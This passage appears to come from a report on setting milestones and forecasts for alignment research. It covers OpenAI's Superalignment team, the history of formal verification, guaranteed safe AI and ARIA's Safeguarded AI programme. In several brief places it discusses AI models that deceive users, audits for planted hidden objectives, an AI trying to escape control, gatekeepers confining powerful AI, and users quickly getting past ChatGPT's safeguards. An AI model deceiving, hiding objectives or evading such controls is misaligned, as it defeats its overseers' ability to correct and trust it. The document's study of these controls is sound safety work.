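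Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. Explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and explanations that took too much effort to understand could make people do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Gunning and colleagues concluded that there was still no universal solution.

These studies are good evidence that tools should be tested on the people who will use them, because a programme that had only measured whether users liked the explanations would have reported a clear success. They are weaker evidence about which technique was best, since the teams worked on different tasks. They also don't establish that the explanations were true, because a person can do better with an explanation that is simpler than what the model computes, or even partly wrong, as long as it identifies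 the right mistake. For a model that may be deceiving its users, the truth of the explanations matters most, and testing it requires something like a blind audit with planted objectives.

### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work.

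This goal had a target date, which most alignment agendas lack. OpenAI also gave a rough test of success, saying that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had been solved. The announcement described three stages: developing a training method that scales, validating the resulting model, and stress-testing the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's techniques caught them. But none of these stages had a published deadline or pass mark, so outsiders could not tell after a year whether the team was on schedule.

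The team did publish measurable work. Burns and colleagues' study of weak supervisors came out that December, and its measure, performance gap recovered, could have served as a milestone if OpenAI had said what score it needed, on which tasks and by when. The promised computing power could also have been a milestone, since it was the easiest part to check, but OpenAI published no schedule for delivering it. In May 2024 both leaders left, Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

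OpenAI's deadline for building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher is still seven months away. In April 2026, Claude agents at Anthropic beat human researchers on the metric "performance gap recovered". It is hard to judge whether that result meets the target, because OpenAI never specified whether the target covers all alignment research or only research with a score to optimise.

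### Writing an alignment milestone

OpenAI's third stage could have become a proper milestone. For example, outsiders would plant hidden objectives in 20 models and leave 20 similar ones clean. By 31 December 2024, auditors who didn't know which were which would have to identify at least 15 of the objectives, with no more than two false alarms. The numbers are only illustrations, but anyone could have checked the result on that date.

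The pass mark should depend on the technique's intended use. If a developer would rely on an audit only if it finds nine in ten objectives, finding 15 of 20 is a reasonable intermediate target but doesn't justify deploying the audit. The milestone should also name a baseline, such as auditors who can only talk to the model.

The test has to be large enough to separate good techniques from bad ones. Suppose a probe that catches 90% of lies would be worth scaling and one that catches 80% would not. If the test has 20 lies and the pass mark is 18, the worse probe passes 21% of the time and the better one fails 32% of the time. With 200 lies and a pass mark of 170, the worse probe passes about 4% of the time and the better one fails about 1%. A good team is less likely to fail by chance if the pass mark is between the two rates, such as 85%, than if it is at the 90% the funder hopes for.

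Someone outside the team should run the test. The team should first attempt the part most likely to fail, unless that part depends on finishing the easier ones. A milestone that depends on another team's work needs a fallback, such as testing the method with an existing tool if the new one hasn't arrived.

The funder and the team should agree in advance what happens after a missed milestone. Stopping at once is seldom right, given how many of ARPA-E's projects recovered from a red rating. A workable rule is to allow one fixed-length extension if the team can explain the miss and name a new result that would confirm the explanation. After a second miss, the funder stops paying for scaling, though a small grant might let one or two people continue. Someone who did not choose the project should make that decision, because the person who championed it has the most to lose by admitting that it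 failed.

Milestones will still need to change, particularly in alignment research, where a new model can make a test obsolete within months. The funder should keep the original wording, the date of each change and the reason for it, and count a milestone as missed if the team lowers the target after seeing disappointing results. ARPA-E's database recorded only additions and deletions, so nobody can tell how many of its green ratings came from better research rather than easier targets.

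## Forecasts about formal methods and what happened

Forecasts, like milestones, are easier to judge when their original wording has been kept. Computer scientists have published predictions about formal verification since the 1960s, and most are now old enough to compare with what happened. The costs of verification are also unusually easy to count, and AI abruptly changed one of them in 2026.

### A small program and its proof

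This program finds the largest number in a list:

```
best = the first number in the list
for each number x in the list:
    if x > best, then best = x
return best
```

A program might be meant to return the largest number in a list. A tester could run it on a thousand lists and still miss one on which it fails, whereas a proof covers every possible list. The proof starts from a specification, which here requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

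The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true while the program runs. Here the invariant is that after the program has read the first *k* numbers, *best* is one of them and none is larger. This is true when *k* is 1. If it is true for *k*, it is also true for *k* + 1, because the program replaces *best* only when the next number is larger. Once the program has read the whole list, the invariant is equivalent to the specification. A proof assistant, software that checks each logical step, can confirm the argument.

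Leaving out half of the specification would be an easy mistake. If it didn't require the result to be in the list, a program that returned the largest number plus one would be provably correct.

### Hope in 1969, doubt in 1979

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, published rules for proving that programs behave as intended in 1969. Tušil, in *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, quotes its opening claim that, in principle, people can deduce everything a program will do from its text. Some researchers went further and hoped that programmers would routinely prove their work correct, but the claim didn't account for how much effort the proofs would take.

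Ten years later, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it, reuse it and find the mistakes, and that nobody would do this for the proof of a program, which is long and dull. They imagined a programmer giving a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and getting back 20,000 lines of proof, but thought that in reality the verifier would reject every large program, because every large program has errors.

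They also pointed out that real specifications are long and keep changing. The French railways' payroll, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Since a one-line change can break a program, they saw no reason to expect an old proof to help with a new version. Someone also has to turn an informal requirement into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the three had made some excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions, partly because they treated the most naive advocates of verification as typical. He admitted there had been quite a few such advocates.

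### Reliable software without proof

By the 1990s programs had become very large, and almost none had been proved correct. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had turned out wrong. Researchers had expected errors to limit the size of software, yet telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code. He cited an analysis attributing only about ten of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors.

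Hoare credited ordinary engineering: design reviews, planned tests, the removal of errors from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. He was puzzled that fixing bugs one at a time worked so well, since nobody controls mosquitoes by swatting them. He explained that most bugs hardly ever cause trouble, so programmers can fix the few harmful ones and live with the rest.

The pessimists had compared proof with the testing of their own day, and then testing improved. Funders of alignment research could make the same mistake if they compare an agenda with today's cheap alternative rather than the one that will exist when the agenda produces results. However, Hoare's explanation holds only if nobody searches for the bugs that rarely cause failures. Attackers do search for them, and an AI system trying to escape control might too.

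Hoare continued to pursue proof, and in 2003 he proposed a grand challenge for computer science, a "verifying compiler" that would prove a program correct before running it. In 2009 he and three colleagues published a manifesto for the wider effort. They planned a fifteen-year international project, which implied a finish in about 2024.

Researchers met the technical part of this goal for small programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes languages such as Dafny and Verus, in which a verifier checks a program against its specification for all possible inputs. For large programs, researchers had to accept weaker guarantees. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that Facebook's Infer tool could check millions of lines of code, but only for a few kinds of error. The tools that gave the strongest guarantees needed PhD-level experts and worked on programs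 of up to about 100,000 lines.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

In 2009 an Australian team proved a complete, practical piece of software correct, which De Millo and colleagues had thought impossible. The software, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C but not the assembly or the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine.

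The kernel's proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C (27 if only the verified lines count). It took about 20 person-years, which is about half a day per line of C at 220 working days a year. Nine of those person-years went into reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The group's total of 25 person-years covers the whole project.

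De Millo and colleagues imagined a program with 67 lines of proof per line of code, which was within a factor of three of seL4's ratio. They wrongly assumed that people would have to read the proof. The seL4 team wrote its proof by hand, but a machine checked it. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and an adaptation to another processor.

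They were more accurate about changes to verified code. Small, local changes to seL4 needed little new proof, but one feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort.

Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems. Four have separate counts for code and proof:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
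|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC, a cryptographic program | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| RockSalt, which confines untrusted code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

The seL4 proof is longer here than in 2009, probably because the team had since proved further properties. The 13 person-years exclude the nine spent on tools and methods. Because the ratios range from 9 to 100, a forecaster who knew only a program's length could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten.

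A short specification can greatly reduce the work of verifying a program. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Its author, Xavier Leroy, had to prove that the translated program always behaves as the original does, a requirement that fits in one sentence. The code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues also credit the compiler's structure, a series of more than ten separate passes that Leroy could verify one at a time.

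In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported that random testing had found 325 bugs in various C compilers. CompCert had bugs too, but only in a part that Leroy had not verified and in his model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. Tests using six years of computer time found no case in which the verified part generated wrong code.

### Attacking a verified drone

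DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), its programme on verified software, by giving professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their documents and source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved properties of the whole system, for example that it would ignore any message without valid credentials, but didn't prove that every line did what it should. The hackers got another six weeks and the new source code, but still failed to break in by radio.

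For the next, harder tests, researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system running a camera program. They did something similar on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The hackers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment and could run any code there. In one test they attacked while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

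This is good evidence that the separation worked, because the attackers started exactly where, according to the proof, they would be harmless. The earlier test is weaker evidence for formal methods. The original quadcopter had no security, so a careful rewrite without proofs might also have kept the hackers out, and DARPA did not test one. The rules barred attacks that required touching the vehicle, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Two of the three people who wrote this account worked at DARPA.

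### What a forecaster could have known in 2009

The most useful indicator in 2009 was proof effort per line. At seL4's rate, a million-line program would have taken 2,300 person-years to prove. The seL4 team expected a second kernel to need 6 person-years of proof work instead of 20, which would cut the million-line total to about 690. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide, so even at the lower rate, proving one such program would have occupied about one expert in seven for a year.

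That calculation assumes that cost grows in proportion to size, which may be too optimistic. In a 2015 study, Matichuk and colleagues, several of them from the seL4 team, compared thousands of proved statements with their proofs. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement length, so a statement twice as long needed a proof about four times as long. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), Klein, Andronick and colleagues present this kind of estimation as one of two ways to extend verification to larger systems.

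A forecaster would also have needed to know the cost of re-verifying software after changes, since most software changes all the time, and how many buyers would lose more to bugs than they would spend on proofs. Together these figures suggest the pattern that held for the next fifteen years, in which specialists verified kernels, compilers and cryptographic code while nearly everyone else kept testing.

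A forecast based on the speed of solvers, the programs that settle logical formulas automatically, would have been more optimistic. On the same machine and the same set of 80 problems, the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds and the best of 2011 about 40. But people still had to do the hard parts of a proof like seL4's. The better indicator was the share of such a proof that a machine could find without help. If that share had started to rise quickly, a forecast based on person-years per line would have gone out of date within a few years.

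### The experts in 2020

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to leading specialists, and 130 replied. Only 27% thought formal methods were ready for extensive use in industry, while 68% said "only to a limited extent". Yet 90% thought their use would definitely or probably spread. That forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, since the question was whether they would spread "eventually". People who have spent their careers on a method also have reasons to expect it to succeed. The respondents were evenly split over whether the future users would be ordinary software engineers or a few skilled experts.

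Garavel and colleagues also asked when a major breakthrough would come:

| Answer | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0% |
| Within 5 years | 12% |
| Within 10 years | 18% |
| Within 25 years | 7% |
| Not really expected | 34% |
| No answer | 29% |

The largest group expected no breakthrough. If AI-written proofs count as one, it came about six years later, and the 18% who chose "within 10 years" were the most accurate.

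When asked whether AI would replace formal methods, 93% of the survey's respondents said that it probably or definitely would not. They seem to have been right, but a question about whether AI could help formal methods would have been more useful. In the comments, 38 people said that the two fields could strengthen each other, and one had already seen AI guide the search for proofs.

### AI agents that write proofs

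In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had started a five-year project with the more modest aim of reducing the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s.

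A month later Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff finished the work in 24 days. They also found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

Both projects had a human proof to follow, so the agents mainly filled in and checked details, which was also most of the work on seL4. But Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to state than the correct behaviour of a kernel. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and mathematicians have agreed on that statement for centuries. De Millo and colleagues had drawn the same contrast between theorems, which are short and stable, and the specifications of real software.

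Results on software were more modest, at least early in the year. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, describes VeriStruct, an AI-assisted system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 data structure modules, including hash maps and B-trees. Another system, 3DGen, turned written internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network message formats, and a verified tool used those descriptions to generate provably correct code for reading the messages. Most of the other results he surveys are on benchmark problems. His article dates from March, before the two big mathematical proofs, so current agents could probably do more.

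These results make it possible to start scoring a forecast by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann. Kleppmann (December 2025) wrote in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. AI models often make things up, but he argued that this hardly matters in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again.

| Part of Kleppmann's forecast | A year later |
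|---|---|
| Proofs will become vastly cheaper | Right about mathematics, and probably about software |
| The difficulty will move to specifications | Right so far |
| Verification will probably go mainstream "in the foreseeable future" | No good sign of it yet, but he set no date |
| Culture, not technology, will soon be what holds it back | Doubtful while specifications are so hard to check |

The forecast about mainstream use needs a threshold before anyone can score it. One possible threshold is that, by the end of 2028, a tenth of the thousand most widely used open-source libraries have a machine-checked proof of some property beyond memory safety. Kleppmann may well be right. As he says, writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 team wrote its main specification in about four person-months, a sixtieth of the time the proof took.

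### Guaranteed safe AI

In alignment, the most ambitious use of these methods is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. (Britain's ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, has funded a programme built on this idea.)

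For example, in an AI system that sets insulin doses, the world model would predict a patient's blood sugar after each dose. The specification might require blood sugar to stay within a certain range, and the verifier might prove that the chance of leaving that range is below one in a million per day. If a full proof is infeasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing power.

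Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify strong confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had better theory, fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade. The comparison makes their proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because everyone agrees on what a collapsed bridge is and engineers can measure the loads.

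The proof covers only part of the risk, which a rough upper limit makes clear:

P(harm) ≤ P(the system breaks the specification, according to the model) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters) + P(the specification permits the harm)

With invented values of 0.1%, 2% and 5%, the total is 7.1%. A verifier that made the first term a thousand times smaller would lower the total only to 7.0%. For the insulin system, the model might be wrong about what happens when the patient skips a meal, and the specification might permit doses that keep blood sugar in range but harm the patient over ten years.

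In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. He thought the most serious threats, especially those involving human biology, were too complex to model. He added that even a perfect model would need detailed, current measurements, which are often impossible to get. He did not expect AI to solve these problems before it became dangerous.

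Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal already contains partial answers. They define the guarantee relative to a world model, so they never claimed certainty about the world. They would use several models when nobody knows which is right and, where feasible, have the models overstate what could go wrong. Tests also rest on assumptions, such as that real use will resemble the test, and a written model at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The HACMS hackers could plan their attacks around a clear list of what the researchers had proved.

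But if the insulin model allowed for everything a patient might conceivably do, no dose would be provably safe, including zero. The model has to rule out some behaviour, and the guarantee then holds only if patients don't do those things. Relying on such an assumption seems manageable for a medical device with decades of data, but not for an AI system that advises governments or runs a research laboratory.

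The 2026 proofs weaken Dickson's doubts about AI only slightly, because he was mainly worried about stating the problem, and the proofs show that AI can help enormously once someone has done that.

### Turning intentions into specifications

Lahiri shows how hard that can be even for a few lines of code. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop the 2 altogether and return 1, 3, 4. An AI model will pick one and write code that looks right.

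Experts can miss such gaps too. An AI model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, so a program that always returned an empty result would be provably correct. The specification should also have required the result to include every shared element.

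An automated check caught the error. It works from examples of correct inputs and outputs, before anyone has written the program. A good specification should accept every correct output and reject outputs that someone has deliberately spoiled:

completeness = spoiled outputs rejected / all spoiled outputs

The check is only as reliable as its examples. The spoiled outputs must resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make, and the correct ones must come from someone who knows what the user wants. Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

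Asking the user to clarify a request can work well. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written versions of a program disagree, then asks the user which output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method takes little effort and targets the cases where the request was unclear.

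A specification is much harder to check when it concerns harm. A developer can see at once that a list shouldn't contain two 2s, but it is harder to say whether a change to a country's electricity market will have harmed people ten years later, and reasonable people would disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest writing definitions for particular settings or learning a range of possible specifications from data. A learned specification could repeat the mistakes of the people who supplied the data, much as preference training does.

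AI has therefore removed much of the labour of finding proofs, which is one obstacle to guaranteed safe AI. Two other obstacles, specifying harm and modelling the world, remain largely in place. A technique is only as ready as its least ready essential part, so easier proofs alone don't raise the readiness level for general-purpose AI. They do make narrower uses more attractive now, such as verifying the software that confines an AI model, where the specification is closer to seL4's than to a definition of harm.

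Funders can test the remaining parts directly. For a specification, they could pay outsiders to find outcomes that satisfy it but most people would call harmful, and record how long each one takes to find. If outsiders keep finding new loopholes quickly, a faster theorem prover won't help. For a world model, the team could publish the limits it predicts for new situations, then count how often actual outcomes fall outside them.

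## The Safeguarded AI programme as a worked case

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder modelled on DARPA, set out in 2024 to build every part of guaranteed safe AI and test the result in the real world. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. In 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, although nobody had missed a milestone.

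### The plan in 2024

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, experts and AI assistants would write the world model and the specification. A powerful AI would design a controller and prove that it meets the specification, and only the controller would go into service.

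One sample specification limits the harm that the AI itself causes:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been if it did nothing) < 1 in 10,000

The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a common doubt.

| Part | The doubt | What the part had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Experts who are not mathematicians can write and refine models and specifications |
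| Machine learning | Provably safe AI can't compete economically | In simulation, a trained controller with a proven limit on risk beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation keeps a system in production use |

By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped to convince the world that gatekeepers could make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years, while delivering more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. The thesis doesn't appear to contain a forecast of how capable general AI models would be by any given date.

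The 15 years and 5% come from a simple model of two rivals who each choose between gatekeepers and unrestricted AI. Gatekeepers make an accident less likely but cost money while the restrictions last. The share of AI's value that a rival keeps is

share kept = γᵀ + *a*(1 − γᵀ)

where *T* is the number of years under restrictions, *a* is the share of unrestricted AI's value available during those years, and γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts each year by the US interest rate of the time. Dalrymple compared three situations:

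| Situation | Years | Value in the meantime | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 | 17% | 66% |

Neither rival wants an agreement at 23%, but at 54% each would accept the restrictions if the other did. These inputs are assumptions, but they show that the plan depended on changing what governments and companies believed as well as on building something that worked.

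### An £18 million call for proposals

In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from June, ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation that would do all the machine learning. The organisation would develop AI that helps experts build world models, reasons consistently from them, checks plans against specifications and trains controllers. Each controller would have a safer backup to take over whenever a check failed.

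For each of these four jobs, applicants had to propose a quantitative metric and measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. They also had to forecast how the metric would change over two years if general progress in AI did not slow down.

The forecast separates a team's own contribution from general progress before the funder pays. Suppose off-the-shelf tools can correctly model 30 of 100 engineering problems, and a team expects to reach 80 by the end of 2027. The £18 million seems to buy 50 extra problems, at £360,000 each. If off-the-shelf tools would reach 70 by then anyway, it buys only 10, at £1.8 million each. The award might still be worthwhile if a lead of a few months were valuable, but the applicant would have to argue for that. Asking for the forecast before the award also gives the funder a record to score later.

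The ARIA call also listed delivery dates for the rest of the programme:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the first requirements for the software |
| July 2026 | The programme narrows the applications to between two and four |
| September 2026 | Theorists hand over a full definition of the language for models, specifications and proofs |
| August–September 2027 | Developers finish the software and the machine-learning organisation takes over its maintenance |
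| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver deployable products or real pilots |

These five deadlines have no pass marks. Two of them also required the machine-learning organisation to exist, and the same kind of dependence had caused problems for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme.

### Cancelled before the deadline

Applying took a lot of work. Proposals ran to 30–50 pages, with up to ten on technical questions and up to 40 on matters such as governance and security. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. In an earlier call that April (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025), ARIA had offered £1 million in total to help up to five teams prepare, and had warned that it might fund nobody.

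Shortly before the 1 October deadline, ARIA cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He now thought many of the abilities the organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive by default, and told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

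ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications work on physical infrastructure but let existing projects finish, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The agency had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan made more sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA said that AI progress had falsified that hypothesis. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

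In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that she made the changes because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She moved the £18 million to the tools and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to verify important software and infrastructure.

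Outside progress can overtake an agenda by supplying one of its parts or by shortening the time in which the agenda would be useful. Both seem to have happened here. Better general models made proofs easier to find, but they also made a 15-year plan for holding back unrestricted AI less realistic. An agenda's readiness level can therefore rise while its chance of mattering falls. A go/no-go review based on the published milestones would have missed this, because the first milestone wasn't due until May 2026.

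### What the cancellation saved and what it lost

If Dalrymple's forecast was right, ARIA avoided spending £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to provide anyway. It also acted within days or weeks, and the plan's own designer gave it up.

Later evidence supports part of the forecast, since Anthropic's agents wrote their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without help from a programme like this. Their success is much weaker evidence about whether AI can train a controller that stays within proven limits and still performs well.

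Applicants also lost time. If ARIA funded five preparatory teams of one or two people for three and a half months, those teams spent about 1.5 to 3 person-years on proposals for an award that no longer existed. ARIA paid for that time, but applicants without a preparatory grant had to fund their own. ARIA's warning that it might fund nobody gave applicants fair notice of a high bar, but they probably expected their proposals to be read before that decision was made.

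ARIA also gave up evidence it could have collected easily. Within weeks, several teams would have submitted forecasts of what general AI would achieve without them, which was the question behind the cancellation. ARIA could have asked for only those forecasts, in two or three pages, before deciding. If teams with £18 million at stake had agreed that general models would do most of the work, that would have been strong support for stopping. If they had disagreed, ARIA would have had specific arguments to check.

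The biggest loss was a test of the original idea, because the programme no longer has a central project to find out whether a certified controller can beat uncertified ones on a complex system. Without that test, neither critics nor supporters can say whether the idea works. A negative result would have been useful to everyone working on guaranteed safe AI.

The argument from international agreement is also weaker than the one from AI progress. Dalrymple planned to create agreement by demonstrating that gatekeepers worked, so a lack of agreement before the demonstration was expected. That lack counts against the plan only if governments would have remained unpersuaded after a successful demonstration. This may well be true, but Ammann doesn't say what changed her estimate or by how much.

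On balance, stopping the award looks reasonable, but ARIA made the decision hard to check because it said AI had exceeded its expectations without ever publishing numerical expectations. A funder can avoid this problem by including a rule about outside progress in the milestones. For example, it could say that it will reconsider an award if off-the-shelf tools close half the gap between the baseline and the team's target before the work begins.

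### Eight weeks at a time

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, came out the same month as the new thesis. The agency wants three to six teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, with £2.5–3.5 million for each team. A separate team will attack the software. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target.

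One suggested target is the software that controls which devices may join a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach one another, even after someone changes a key or revokes a device's access. It would assume that the encryption works and that the system for issuing identities is trustworthy, so an attacker who obtained a genuine identity by fraud could still get in.

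This is a better test than a team's own demonstration. The attackers can watch the work throughout and use AI, and the teams must publish their specifications and proofs. But a week is short for attacking several systems at once, since DARPA's hackers had six weeks in HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. Her experience gives the agency expertise in its new focus, but may also bias it towards that focus.

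The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further round that closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. In early December ARIA was still promising on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the teams from the first call "in the coming months", so there are no public results to judge yet. The theorists' language was due in September, but that month ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an intended output, a single definition as long as a dissertation.

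### Readiness before and after the change

The grades below use the scale for alignment techniques and are rough judgements.

| Claim | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original: gatekeepers can control critical infrastructure | 3 | Proven limits exist for trained controllers of small, simple systems |
| Original: gatekeepers can make very powerful general AI safe | 2 | Dalrymple specified the concept, but nobody can yet specify harm in general |
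| Revised: AI agents can verify important security software | 4 | They have verified small components, but independent attackers have not yet tested the results |
| Revised: one set of tools can serve many fields | 2 | Theorists are still defining the language |

Security software verified mostly by people would reach at least level 6, because outside hackers failed to break into the HACMS vehicles. AI agents get a lower level because the evidence for them comes mainly from benchmarks. The ARIA call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of its tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Newer models would probably do better, but the models did not have to write the specifications themselves.

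The programme's leading claim has moved from level 3 to level 4, mostly because ARIA chose an easier problem. Secure software could protect society from attackers who use AI and help confine a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the model pursue what people intend. The new plan relies on other alignment research. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Proof checkers don't remove that dependence, because the same models might help people write the specifications.

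### What would count as success by the end of 2027

ARIA will judge the cybersecurity teams on criteria such as the precision of the specification, the realism of the assumed threats, performance under attack and the prospects for adoption. None of these has a pass mark, and Ammann plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious, so ARIA could call almost any result a success. The pass marks below are suggestions that ARIA has not adopted.

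| Claim | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes verification practical | Two teams each verify over 17,000 lines of demanding code, attackers break none of the proved properties, and an outside organisation uses one system in production | Systems stay small, or attackers keep exploiting gaps in the specifications |
| The new tools add something | Agents with the tools finish sooner or more cheaply than the best ordinary agents without them | Ordinary agents do just as well |
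| Experts can write specifications | Non-mathematicians in two fields write them, and outside reviewers find few serious gaps | Only specialists can use the tools |
| Certified controllers can compete | One beats current practice on performance and robustness, with a proven limit on risk | A fair comparison shows that the guarantee costs too much performance |

The 17,000-line figure is based on the verification of the seL4 microkernel. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a team of four working for 15 months could verify about 1,700 lines in its five person-years, so 17,000 would be a tenfold improvement. The financial saving would be less than tenfold, because ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle.

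Testing the tools should take few resources because the specifications will be public. At the end of 2027, anyone could give a specification to the best general AI agents available and see how far they get without the programme's software. ARIA would then have an answer to the question it asked its machine-learning applicants in 2025.

The question in the last row may go unanswered. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British teams in the original applications area, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few that have made exceptional progress. One team, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. ARIA could still test part of the original idea, for far less than £18 million, by paying a team like this to compare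 a certified planning tool with the methods companies already use.

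## Weighing expert judgement and deciding whether to scale

ARIA gave up its £18 million award because a few people who knew the programme well had changed their minds. Most funding decisions depend on judgement of this kind. An indicator can raise or lower an estimate of the probability that an agenda will work, but the initial estimate is a judgement, which might come from a panel of reviewers, a member of the funder's staff or, lately, an AI model.

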